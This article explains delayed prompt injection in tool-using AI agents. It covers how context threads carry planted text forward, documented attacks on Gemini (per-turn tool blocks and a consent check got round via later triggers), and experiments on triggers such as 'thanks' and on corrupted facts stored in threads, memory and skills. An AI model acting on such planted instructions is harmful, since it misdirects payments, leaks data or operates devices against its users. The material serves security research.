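# Delayed prompt injection in AI agents and the cost of isolating their contexts

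## How an AI agent's context is assembled

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools. It takes an action, such as searching a mailbox, opening a file, running code or sending a payment, then reads the result and chooses its next action. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that the model will read, hoping it will follow them as though they came from its user. In the familiar case, the agent opens a hostile web page and misbehaves immediately. In a delayed prompt injection, the agent reads the hostile text, continues its normal work, and takes the attacker's action many steps later, often in response to an ordinary request.

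On each call, an agent's language model receives one long text, its context, which contains all the information the model has beyond its training: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's messages, the model's own earlier outputs and the results that tools returned. An outsider's text that enters the context at one step usually stays there for later steps, which makes delayed injection possible.

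### The agent loop

A language model keeps nothing between calls, and a conversation does not change its weights, the numbers fixed by training. The harness, the program around the model, provides continuity by storing the sequence of messages, called the thread, and building each new context from it. The harness also runs the tools. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, every request carries the full conversation history by default.

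*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the user's request to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a tool call, a request that the harness run a particular tool with particular inputs. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the call and its output to the previous input, and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model answers the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls. When the user writes again, the harness appends that message too, and the loop restarts with all the earlier turns still in the input.

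Suppose an office assistant has access to a company's mailbox, calendar and bank account, and each call to its model counts as one step. An employee asks the assistant to summarise what a supplier has sent. At step 1 the model requests a listing of the mail folder. At step 2, with the listing in its context, it requests a document attached to the newest message. The harness fetches the document, so the context of step 3 includes the supplier's text, and the model writes its summary. At step 4 the employee asks for a meeting room. After more errands, at step 40, the employee asks the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice.

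| Part of the context, in order | Author | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and list of tools | Operator | yes | yes | yes |
| Request to summarise the supplier's mail | Employee | yes | yes | yes |
| Call for the folder listing | Model | yes | yes | yes |
| Folder listing | Mail program, with subject lines from outside senders | yes | yes | yes |
| Call for the document | Model | yes | yes | yes |
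| The supplier's document | Supplier | yes | yes | yes |
| Summary of the document | Model | no | yes | yes |
| Request to book a room | Employee | no | yes | yes |
| Outputs of steps 4 to 39, with the tool results and user messages among them | Model, tools, employee | no | no | yes |
| Request to pay the invoice | Employee | no | no | yes |

The supplier's document is in all three contexts and in every one between them, 38 calls in total. It stays there because the harness appends new messages to the existing context, even though the agent didn't need the document to book a room. By step 4 the thread also contains the summary, so anything the model copied into it from the document now appears a second time, as text written by the model.

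Because the model rereads the whole context at every call, the total number of tokens it reads grows with the square of the number of steps (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). If the opening material takes *s* tokens and each step adds *m* more, the model reads *s* + (*k* − 1)*m* tokens at call *k*, and *ns* + *mn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* calls. With *s* = 5,000 and *m* = 1,000, the context at step 40 is 44,000 tokens long, and the model has read 980,000 tokens in total. Bolin acknowledges that the data Codex sends grows quadratically. Prompt caching reduces the computation by reusing earlier results for the unchanged beginning of the context.

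A thread like this one is too short to push the supplier's document out of the context. Several Claude models from autumn 2026 accept a million tokens of context, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, and the example fills less than a twentieth of that. The task may also be too short to trigger compaction, in which a model-written summary replaces a long thread. Since 2 November 2026, Anthropic has also offered a beta feature called message threads, which stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers so that each request carries only the new messages. The model still works from the whole conversation.

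### Roles

Each message in the context has a role. The usual roles are system for the operator's instructions, user for the person who sets the task, assistant for the model's own outputs, and tool for tool results. OpenAI's interface also has a developer role, and Bolin gives its order of priority as system, developer, user, assistant. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed that models learn to follow such an order, with tool results at the bottom, and researchers now call this the instruction hierarchy.

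A model receives the roles as markers in a single stream of text, and it learns in training to give more weight to the words after one marker than to the words after another. It has no internal component that enforces this priority the way an operating system enforces file permissions. An operating system stops a program without the right permission from writing to a protected file, and nothing in the program's text can change that.

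A role label does not prove who wrote the text. Codex gathers instructions from several files and puts them, along with a description of the working folder, under the user role, though the user may have typed none of this in the conversation. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that developers can write them. The newest Claude models have one integrity check. If a developer's code alters an earlier message and then sends back reasoning that Claude Fable 5.2 produced later in the conversation, the request fails. This guards the history against later edits, but a supplier's document that entered the conversation in the normal way still passes.

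Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined what role markers do inside a model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each marker and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which marker surrounded a passage. When they then put the tool marker around user messages from 200 real conversations, the classifier still assigned the messages to the user role with an average probability of 76 to 88%, depending on the model. If the models had relied on the markers, that probability should have been close to zero. In 1,000 attempted injections against an agent, the success rate rose from 2% among the attempts that registered as least user-like to 70% among those that registered as most user-like. The study covered four open-weight models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, so how far the results apply to the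 largest commercial models is an open question.

Models differ in how they handle conflicting instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 cases in which a lower-priority message conflicts with a higher-priority one. On average, the models upheld the system prompt against the user 84.6% of the time, and the user's task against instructions in a tool result 69.6% of the time. In the tool-result cases, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every injected instruction, while Qwen 3 235B resisted 5.4% of them. All three researchers work for HiddenLayer, a security company, and both models now have successors. A perfect score on fixed test cases is also weaker evidence of security than it looks. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human attackers who could adapt their attacks regularly got through to models with near-perfect benchmark results.

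An instruction's position in the context also affects whether a model follows it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, keeping the wording fixed and varying only their position, role and source label. Of the replies that followed one of two conflicting lines, 72 to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, but only 23 to 63% did when they were in separate messages. With separate messages, Qwen 3 models tended to follow the later one, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models the developer message. In tasks with tools and files, a policy at the start of the system message prevailed less often than the same text in a labelled user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points, in every model and setting. At most 2.92% of the replies to a pair of conflicting lines mentioned the conflict or hedged.

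These conflicts concerned harmless things such as file locations and output formats, and the largest model had 122 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for a frontier model handling a suspicious payment. Still, if the office assistant's model favours later messages, it will tend to follow the employee's request at step 40 over an older line that contradicts it. But a line in the supplier's document can avoid contradicting the request by settling something the employee left open, such as which account to pay.

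### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when chatbots had only just gained web search. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues showed, on Bing's GPT-4 chat among other systems, that somebody with no access to the conversation could steer a model by leaving text where the model would retrieve it. Those systems are long out of date, but their diagnosis, that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, has lasted better. They also noticed that an injection could persist across sessions if the assistant copied it into its memory.

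In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey of 78 papers, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because they hold trusted prompts and untrusted tool results in the same context, with only textual separators between them. Ordinary programs, by contrast, take different kinds of input through separate interfaces.

One defence is to have the model treat tool results as information and never as instructions. McCauley and colleagues tried a mild version, a warning in the system prompt. The most detailed warning raised average resistance from 63.4% to 76.2% but did not improve Qwen 3 235B's. A stricter version is difficult because agents often have to act on what they read. Wang and colleagues call such work context-dependent and argue that most benchmarks leave it out, which makes defences that block such material look better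 than they are. The office assistant, for example, needs an amount, a due date and an account number from the supplier to pay the invoice. Ignoring the document would protect the assistant from it but leave the assistant unable to do the job.

### Orchestrators and subagents

Many systems divide work among several agents. An orchestrator is an agent or program that plans a task and assigns parts of it to other agents, and a subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do one part of a task. Anthropic's guide to subagents in its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, describes the usual arrangement. The subagent has its own thread and starts with a written assignment from the parent, without the parent's conversation. Its tool calls stay in its own thread and only its final message returns to the parent's, so it can read dozens of files without adding any of them to the main conversation.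 For runs with dozens or hundreds of agents, Anthropic suggests moving the orchestration into a script that runs outside the conversation.

If the office assistant had sent a subagent to read the supplier's document, the main thread would hold the subagent's report instead of the document. The report is a narrower channel for the supplier's text, but it comes from a model that has read that text, and it would stay in the thread until step 40, just as the document did. Anthropic's toolkit also has forks, which are subagents that begin with a copy of the parent's conversation. If the assistant had read the document itself and started a fork at step 20, the fork would have had the supplier's text in its context from its first call.

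### Attack success rate and utility

Experiments on these attacks often report two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended action takes place. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment for agents that use tools, measures utility both with and without attacks. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which it solves the user's task despite an injection and without side effects from it.

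Researchers report attack success rate and utility together because either is easy to perfect alone. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but its utility is also zero.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on how many times they can try. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which builds on AgentDojo, therefore adds a metric for the share of cases in which at least one of *N* attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, that share is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. An attack that works 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of working at least once in fifty tries. Real attempts on one agent are unlikely to be fully independent, but a supplier who can send a new document every week still has a better than 2% chance of succeeding at least once.

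### Acting at once and acting later

Now suppose the supplier's document contains an injection. It may act when the model reads it. At step 3, the employee has asked for a summary, but the assistant tries to forward the company's mail to a stranger. This attempt appears next to the document in the log and has nothing to do with the request, so a person or program that compares the action with the request has a fair chance of catching it.

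Alternatively, nothing unusual happens at step 3. The summary is accurate and the employee gets a meeting room. At step 40 the employee asks for the payment, and the assistant sends the money to the wrong account. The payment looks like the one requested because the employee did want to pay this supplier, and the text that misdirected it arrived 37 steps earlier. The employee's message was the trigger, the later event that leads the assistant to act on planted text.

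A model that is highly resistant to the first kind of injection may not resist the second. McCauley and colleagues gave each test case a single user turn, so Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score against injected instructions covers only text that had just entered the context. The score does not show what the model would do if the text stayed in the thread through dozens of unrelated requests and the employee then asked for a payment.

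## Planted instructions that wait for a trigger

A delayed injection has four stages: planting, dormancy, trigger and action. In the office assistant's case, the supplier's document arrives at step 3, the assistant runs errands from step 4 to step 39, it is asked to pay the invoice, and it pays the wrong account.

### What the context holds at each stage

Suppose the document contains an instruction that applies only once the employee asks for a payment. At step 3, the context ends with that document, under the tool role. A model that would later obey the instruction and a model that would ignore it both write the summary at this step. Unless the model remarks on the odd passage, a reader can't tell from its output what it will do later.

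Until the trigger condition is met, the model rereads the planted instruction at each call and continues with its assigned tasks, with nothing running in the background.

The trigger is usually an ordinary message from the user. The attacker cannot read the conversation or write that message, so they have to guess what the user will say when they prepare the document. Once the user sends a matching message, it appears at the end of the context under the user role and satisfies the rule planted earlier. If the model follows the rule, the harness runs the tool call with the user's permissions.

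Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, formally define this attack and call it an explosive prompt. At step *j*₁, a user request makes the agent fetch the attacker's text, and the agent's tool calls must match those it would have made had the text been clean. At a later step *j*₂, a user message containing the trigger *t* must lead the model to make the attacker's tool calls. The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden rule that someone trains into a model so that a chosen cue sets off a chosen behaviour. An explosive prompt gives an unmodified model the same kind of rule through one document. The rule lasts only until the thread ends, unless the agent has copied it somewhere more permanent.

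An attacker's chance of success is roughly *q* × *p*, where *q* is the probability that the trigger arrives while the text is still in the context and *p* is the probability that the model then acts on it. *q* is high for a trigger such as "thanks" and low for one tied to a single executive's name or a single date, but the narrower trigger lets the attacker choose the victim and keeps the attack dormant everywhere else. Szczepaniak's team scripted the user so that the trigger always arrived, making *q* equal to 1, so their results measure only *p*.

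The supplier could also plant a false account number with no condition attached, which would become relevant when the agent was asked to pay. The experiments tested only planted instructions, so their rates do not cover false facts like this one.

### A safeguard that lasted one turn

In November 2023 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, was testing Bard, the Google chatbot that became Gemini. The resulting post, Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* (2024), describes a safeguard and a way round it. When Gemini read material containing an injection, it would run its flight, hotel and YouTube tools at the injection's bidding. It would not run the Workspace tool, which opens the user's email and documents. Rehberger concluded that Google blocked sensitive tools during any turn in which outside text had entered the context. (A turn is everything the assistant does between one user message and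 the next.)

The block ends with the turn, but the outsider's text stays in the context. The rule still has some logic to it. Within the turn, the outsider's text is the newest material, so a sudden attempt to open private files is suspicious, while a new user message is fresh evidence of what the user wants. A block that lasted for the whole conversation would also be a nuisance, since one email read in the morning would stop the assistant from opening any document that afternoon.

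Rehberger's test email contained an instruction for Gemini to follow when the user asked the next question. As Google intended, Gemini did not run the Workspace tool after retrieving the email. When Rehberger asked another question, Gemini ran the tool though he had not requested it, found a file in his Drive and printed it in the chat. The harm was small because Google had already closed the route by which the file could have gone from the chat to an outsider. Google confirmed that it was tracking the problem, but Rehberger could not find out what it planned to do.

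In late 2024 Rehberger used the same method against Gemini's long-term memory, which stores facts about a user across conversations, and he published the result in February 2025. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains that Gemini also did not write to memory while it processed untrusted material. Rehberger uploaded a document and asked for a summary. Text planted in the document made Gemini end its summary with a condition and a friendly question, and a one-word reply was enough to trigger the memory tool. Gemini then stored invented facts about the user. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low. Rehberger acknowledged that the attack depends on the user replying and that Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory.

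In both demonstrations, Gemini's reply included the planted text. When the trigger came, the thread therefore held a copy of the instruction under the assistant role, which made the outsider's words look like the model's own.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need*, showed that these attacks can have physical consequences. They sent calendar invitations to their own accounts, with instructions in the event titles. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events and then thanked it, Gemini opened the windows of an apartment, switched on the boiler, or joined a video call that streamed video of the user to the attacker. In the attack that deleted calendar events, almost any English reply would trigger the deletion.

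Delay mattered here because Google had divided the system into an orchestrator and separate agents for the calendar, the home devices and so on. Each agent's context was private, and only the orchestrator could start another agent, so an injection in the calendar agent could not directly reach the windows. But the calendar agent returned its output, including the event title, to the orchestrator. This put the instruction in the orchestrator's context, and the orchestrator followed it when the user said thanks.

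Nassi and colleagues informed Google in February 2025 and delayed publication while the company worked on defences. Google reported that it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and classifiers to detect injections.

SafeBreach, the security company where Yair worked, then tested the new defences and reported in *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) that a plain delayed instruction now failed on every attempt. Gemini's voice assistant would still open a window if the user asked, or if Gemini proposed it and the user said yes. The researcher inferred from this that a check compared the user's latest message with Gemini's latest output to see whether a bare "yes" made sense as permission.

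That check is better than the one from 2023 because it takes into account what the user might have agreed to, not just whether a new turn has begun. Its weakness is that an injection can influence one of the two messages it compares. SafeBreach used a phone notification to plant text that made Gemini output a harmless question alongside a request for permission that the check could read but the user would not notice or understand. When the user answered the harmless question, the check counted the answer as consent to the request. SafeBreach reported this to Google in August 2025, and in November Google confirmed that improved classifiers had stopped it.

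### The matched-pairs experiment

These demonstrations show that particular attacks worked on particular days, but not how often such attacks work or whether the delay itself helps. Szczepaniak and colleagues, including Nassi, built 896 pairs of attacks to measure both. The attacks in each pair had the same malicious goal, carrier document and simulated workplace, but one told the agent to act immediately and the other told it to act when the user later said or did something.

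Each attack ran as a two-turn conversation in AgentDojo, using its banking, Slack, travel and workspace environments. On the first turn, the user asked for something harmless, and the agent retrieved the document while doing it. On the second turn, the user sent the trigger. The user sent the same second message when testing the immediate form, so both forms had two chances to succeed. An attack counted as a success only if the model made the tool call the goal required, such as sending money, and the call ran and changed the simulated environment.

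The team tested seven models in August 2026. Four were open-weight models (two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5), run in a compressed 4-bit form. The others were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Grok-4.20 that does not reason before answering. Most of the seven now have successors. The figures below are success rates in per cent.

| Model | Immediate | Delayed | Delayed, closing remark as trigger | Delayed, task word as trigger |
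|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 59.6 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.1 | 26.1 | 40.4 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0 | 19.4 | 31.1 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 18.6 | 24.9 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 24.6 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 16.5 | | |

Delayed attacks succeeded more often than immediate ones on every model, and each difference was statistically significant. On Grok-4.20, 306 of the 896 delayed attacks succeeded and none of the immediate ones did. Without Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the mean success rate for immediate attacks falls from 2.4% to about 0.5%, while the mean for delayed attacks barely changes, at 16.2%.

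In 10.3% of delayed attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, the model carried out the instruction on the first turn, before the condition was met. Fewer than half of the successful attacks on it were dormant, meaning that the model did nothing malicious on the first turn and then acted on the second. Nearly all successful attacks on Grok-4.20 and Llama 3.1 70B were dormant. The small model seems to follow injected text fairly indiscriminately, while the larger ones wait until the condition is met.

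Closing remarks such as "thanks" and "bye" were the strongest triggers on every model except Qwen2.5 72B, whose rates were very low for all triggers. Words that ask for a task came next. A third group, which the researchers call meta references, worked in at most 2.3% of attempts on every model except Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers point out that people pay little attention at the end of a conversation, which is a good reason for an attacker to choose a closing remark. But inattention cannot explain these rates, because a script played the user.

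The task-word column is the closer match for the office assistant, whose trigger is a request to pay. The rates in that column are lower, but still far from zero on most models. Success also depends on the attacker's goal. For financial fraud, the delayed form succeeded in 42% of attempts on Llama 3.1 70B, 38% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 36% on Grok-4.20 and 25% on GPT-4.1, but never on either Qwen2.5 model.

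The researchers conclude that the danger is greatest for capable, well-aligned models, the ones that resist ordinary injections. Their table supports a weaker claim, that resistance to immediate injections predicted almost nothing about resistance to delayed ones in their tests. Five of the seven models followed at most 0.1% of the immediate instructions, but they followed between 2.1% and 34.2% of the delayed ones. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B are about the same size and were almost equally resistant to immediate attacks, yet Llama followed delayed instructions at twelve times Qwen's rate.

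### Nine products

A bare model with a one-line system prompt has fewer protections than a commercial product, so the same team attacked eight coding agents and Google Assistant in August 2026. For the coding agents, they placed the attack in the description file of a software repository they controlled. The user asked the agent to download and read the repository, then sent a harmless follow-up containing the trigger word. An attack succeeded if sensitive data that the researchers had planted reached a server they ran. For Google Assistant, the attacks aimed to do things like operate home devices and delete calendar events.

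Delayed attacks succeeded least often on OpenAI's Codex (43%) and most often on Google's Gemini CLI (83%), with Anthropic's Claude Code at 50% and GitHub Copilot at 70%. Immediate attacks succeeded once in 30 attempts on Gemini CLI and failed every time on the other eight products.

With 30 attempts of each kind per product, the margins of error are wide. Codex's 43% has a 95% interval of 27% to 61%, and Gemini CLI's is 66% to 93%. Those two probably differ, but the other seven products, at 50% to 70%, are too close to rank. The gap between the delayed and immediate forms is still much too large to be due to chance.

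Two other choices in the study may have affected the gap. The researchers compared the delayed attacks with only one simple style of immediate attack, and they acknowledge that a stronger one could narrow the difference. They also ran most of the products on small or fast models. Codex used a mini model with reasoning set to low, Claude Code used Claude Haiku 4.5, and Gemini CLI used a Flash-Lite model. The gap could be larger or smaller with the most capable model in the same product.

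Every product's rate is higher than the highest overall rate in the matched-pairs experiment, which was 34.2% for Grok-4.20. The trigger is probably part of the reason, since the product tests used a preset word such as "thanks", the kind of trigger that worked best on the bare models. The attacks and tasks also differed.

Half of the 30 delayed attacks on Google Assistant succeeded, even though Google had confirmed to SafeBreach nine months earlier that its classifiers stopped delayed tool calls. Szczepaniak and colleagues are withholding attack details until they notify all the vendors, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the classifiers missed a new phrasing or something else had changed.

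### Why the delay works

Szczepaniak and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the instruction is fresh, untrusted data on the first turn, but by the second turn it has become part of the conversation history, which they describe as trusted. The other is that developers trained models to resist commands to act now, and a condition about the future does not resemble such a command.

The team's most useful evidence comes from Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers hardened against injection. They trained it by preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies to make a model more likely to give the better one. Here, the better reply followed the legitimate instruction instead of the injected one. The team ran Meta-SecAlign-70B and the unmodified model on 2,002 pairs of attacks.

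| Model | Immediate | Delayed, acted on first turn | Delayed, acted on second turn | Delayed, either turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 12.0 | 17.1 | 27.5 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.8 | 11.8 |

The hardening eliminated every success on the first turn, whether the instruction was immediate or delayed, but only about a third of those on the second turn. The researchers estimate that the 11.8% may also be two or three points too low, because some of the model's requests may have exceeded the context limit and come back empty.

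This fits the idea that hardening protects the model when it reads the data and wears off once the data becomes history. But age alone cannot be the explanation. In the seven-model experiment, the immediate instruction was also in the history on the second turn, in the same place as the delayed one, and no model acted on it then. An old instruction apparently needs a condition that the new message satisfies. One flaw in the comparison is that the model had usually ignored the immediate instruction on the first turn, and its own reply may have encouraged it to keep doing so.

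The condition might help because the model takes the user's reply for a direct request to run the tool, as Rehberger's Embrace The Red account of the Gemini attacks describes. That alone doesn't explain why closing remarks worked better than task words, since a user who asks for work is at least asking for something. One possibility is that "thanks" leaves the model with nothing else to do, so the planted instruction has no competing request. Nobody has tested this directly. A simple test would keep the planted text fixed and vary only how much legitimate work the trigger message asks for.

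If the training explanation is right, a model should improve once its training includes delayed attacks. The researchers tested this by training Meta-SecAlign further on 1,200 examples of the two-turn situation. They left the triggers "thanks", "bye", "ok" and "sure" out of the examples to see whether the model would also resist triggers it had not been trained on. The best version still followed 9.6% of the delayed attacks, and longer training raised this slightly, to 10.4%. This suggests that the fix is harder than adding some missing examples, but it does not show that training cannot solve the problem, because a single pass over 1,200 examples is very little training by the standards of a large laboratory. The text classifiers that the team retrained on delayed attacks, and its own detector, DeFuse, learned to recognise these attacks far more easily than Meta-SecAlign learned to resist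 them.

The Qwen2.5 models also complicate the training explanation. They date from 2024 and followed hardly any of the delayed instructions, often describing the planted text as a phishing attempt. Special training against delayed injection probably wasn't what protected them, because the attack had hardly been studied at the time.

The Llama 3.3 70B results are also a reason for caution about the size of the effect. The unmodified model followed 18.7% of the immediate attacks, while the closely related Llama 3.1 70B followed 0.1% in the earlier experiment, which used a different set of pairs. Delay added about nine percentage points on Llama 3.3, a useful gain for an attacker but much smaller than the jump from 0.1% to 26.1% on Llama 3.1. The gain from waiting seems to depend heavily on how poorly the immediate attack performs, which varies with the test.

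### Figures from the model makers

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77% of attempts on average. For direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, the figure was about 0.05%. OpenAI ran the direct tests with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find such attacks. These percentages come from OpenAI's test environments and are not estimates of how often a real deployment will fail.

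Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5, had the best result to date on a prompt-injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, an outside company. A commentary on the next release, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports a further improvement against indirect injection. According to VentureBeat, Google's card for Gemini 3 described gains over earlier models but gave no absolute success rates. The same article says that Anthropic gave separate figures for four kinds of agent environment and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 had no such breakdown.

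Neither a single average nor a breakdown by environment separates injections that act at once from those that wait, so a model can have a low average even if it often follows delayed injections. If one injection in twenty were delayed, and a model followed delayed injections as often as Grok-4.20 did while resisting all others, its average would be 1.7%, less than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's figure.

The matched-pairs experiment did not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and its rates for older models cannot be used as estimates for these. A stronger model might be better at noticing that a condition in a supplier's document should not govern a payment, but it might also be better at remembering the condition and carrying it out at the right moment, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama was compared with the 8-billion one. Only a test that delays the trigger until a later turn can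 show which effect is larger.

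## How long planted content stays effective

In the matched-pairs experiment, the trigger came one turn after the planting, but the office assistant runs errands for 37 steps before the employee asks for the payment. The employee might also ask a week later in a new conversation. The effect of this delay depends on where the planted content is. Text in the thread becomes a smaller part of the context with every step, while text stored outside the thread stays the same, and the harness can load it into each new conversation.

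### Planted instructions and corrupted facts

In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built 1,896 test cases and ran them on seven models in May 2026. Each delayed case has two turns. In the first, the agent reads an outsider's text during an ordinary task. In the second, the user asks for something harmless, and fixed rules check whether the agent made the attacker's tool calls with the attacker's values. Another model simulated the tools, so the agents sent no real money or mail. The planted text stayed in the thread, in a memory store or in a reusable skill, which is a written procedure that the agent consults before a certain kind of task.

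The planted content in these cases is either an instruction that tells the model to do something the user did not ask for, or a corrupted fact that changes a value the agent will need for something the user does ask for.

In the supplier example, suppose an outsider has broken into the supplier's mailbox and sends a document that presents a false account number as the one now on file. At step 40, the employee asks the assistant to pay the invoice to the account on file, without typing the number. The assistant takes the false number from the thread and calls the right tool with the right supplier and amount. The document contains no command that the model could refuse and no condition that it has to remember. A filter that looks for commands would find nothing, since a genuine notice of new bank details could use the same words.

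In one simulated case, Qwen3.5-Flash responded to an immediate attack by asking for confirmation before deleting a product from an online shop. But when the attacker had planted a false product number in the thread, the model deleted the wrong product as soon as the user asked it to remove a discontinued one.

The table gives success rates in per cent for attacks through the thread, next to immediate attacks with the same goals.

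| Model | Instruction, immediate | Instruction, in thread | Fact, immediate | Fact, in thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1 | 37.7 | 27.3 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.3 | 21.3 | 94.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.9 | 74.1 | 32.0 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3.1 | 13.0 | 2.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.1 | 42.0 | 14.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 3.7 | 13.0 | 0.7 | 80.0 |
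| Mean | 8.8 | 27.0 | 14.1 | 68.9 |

Planted instructions succeeded more often on average when they were delayed, as Szczepaniak and colleagues also found, but two models account for most of the gain. Without DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, the mean success rate in the thread is 14.6%, against 8.2% for immediate attacks. Corrupted facts in the thread succeeded more often than immediate attacks on every model, and even the most resistant model used them in 44.7% of cases. Delay explains only part of that gap. The immediate version orders the model to carry out the harmful action at once, so the comparison changes the form of the attack as well as its timing.

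GPT-5.4 followed none of the 162 instructions planted in its thread, but 35.2% of those planted in memory and 34.6% of those in skills. The thread result may also depend on the trigger. In the main cases, the instruction was set to take effect when the later request called for a particular tool. In a smaller test with 50 cases per trigger type, the two Qwen3.5 models followed 12% of instructions with that trigger, but 82% and 88% of those triggered by a mention of a time. Li and colleagues did not try the other triggers on GPT-5.4.

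The benchmark's system prompt probably raised the rates for corrupted facts, because it told the agent to call the tools without asking the user about missing details. An assistant that read the account number back before paying would give an employee who knew the right number a chance to catch the error.

Asking the user does not always prevent an attack. In a third type of case, the planted instruction lacked information the attacker needed, such as the name of a private file, so the agent had to get it from the user first. Immediate attacks of this type succeeded in 0.5% of cases, and those in the thread in 25.7%. A generally cooperative simulated user answered the questions, so real users might give away less.

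Li and colleagues repeated the attacks in OpenCode, a real coding agent, using isolated workspaces with working files, databases and web requests. Averaged over the three places where text could be planted, corrupted facts succeeded in 60% of cases on Qwen3.5-Plus and 74% on DeepSeek-V3.2, while planted instructions succeeded in 46% and 18%. The simulated tools were therefore not the only reason for the high rates.

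### Distance inside one thread

To test the effect of distance, the same team inserted up to 20 harmless interactions between the planting and the trigger. They tested only corrupted facts, and only on Qwen3.5-Plus. Success fell from 62.7% to 40.7% through the thread, from 49.3% to 42.7% through memory, and from 68.5% to 63.1% through skills. With about 150 cases at each distance, the drop in the thread is too large to be chance, while the changes for memory and skills are within the margin of error.

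A corrupted fact in a thread weakens with distance, but slowly. If the decline were steady, the success rate would take about 30 interactions to halve. One interaction usually takes several steps, so the office assistant's 40 steps are well within the range the experiment covered.

Planted instructions may fade faster. *SEAL* (2026) found that simple instructions planted through an agent's tools lost much of their effect as the agent worked through successive rounds of a task. The suspected cause was that, as the context grew, the model stopped mentioning the trigger condition in its reasoning and so never made the tool call. *SEAL* tested this by prewriting the start of the model's reasoning so that it mentioned the condition. The attack's success rate on Qwen 2.5 7B then rose from zero to about 90% and stayed high from round to round. The planted text had been in the context throughout,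 but the model had not used it. Qwen 2.5 7B is small and old, and planted instructions may fade less in a model that keeps better track of a long context.

The number of steps between planted text and a later action is also a poor measure of how closely the two are connected. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) represented agent runs as graphs and counted the links between the injected text and a sensitive action. This count differed from the number of steps by a median of nine. In the supplier example, the document comes 37 steps before the payment, but the two are directly linked if the assistant takes the account number from the document. The researchers caution that a short path does not predict that an attack will succeed, and that a recorded path does not prove the agent used the text.

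### Memory, skills and scheduled tasks

An agent can carry planted content out of a thread by saving it in memory, a skill or a scheduled task. The harness or the model consults the notes in memory in later conversations. A skill returns to the context when the agent takes on the kind of task it describes. A scheduled task runs at a set time, with no user present.

Each of these adds a stage that the thread does not have. In a thread, planting needs no cooperation from the model, because the harness keeps every tool result. To plant something in memory, an attacker usually has to get the model to write it there, which is an action the model can decline. (In some products, a separate program writes the memories.) Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, split the success rate accordingly:

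success = Pr(plant) × Pr(trigger given plant)

Here Pr(plant) is the probability that the agent stores the planted content, and Pr(trigger given plant) is the probability that it later acts on that content. The second factor depends on both whether a suitable occasion arises and how the model responds to it.

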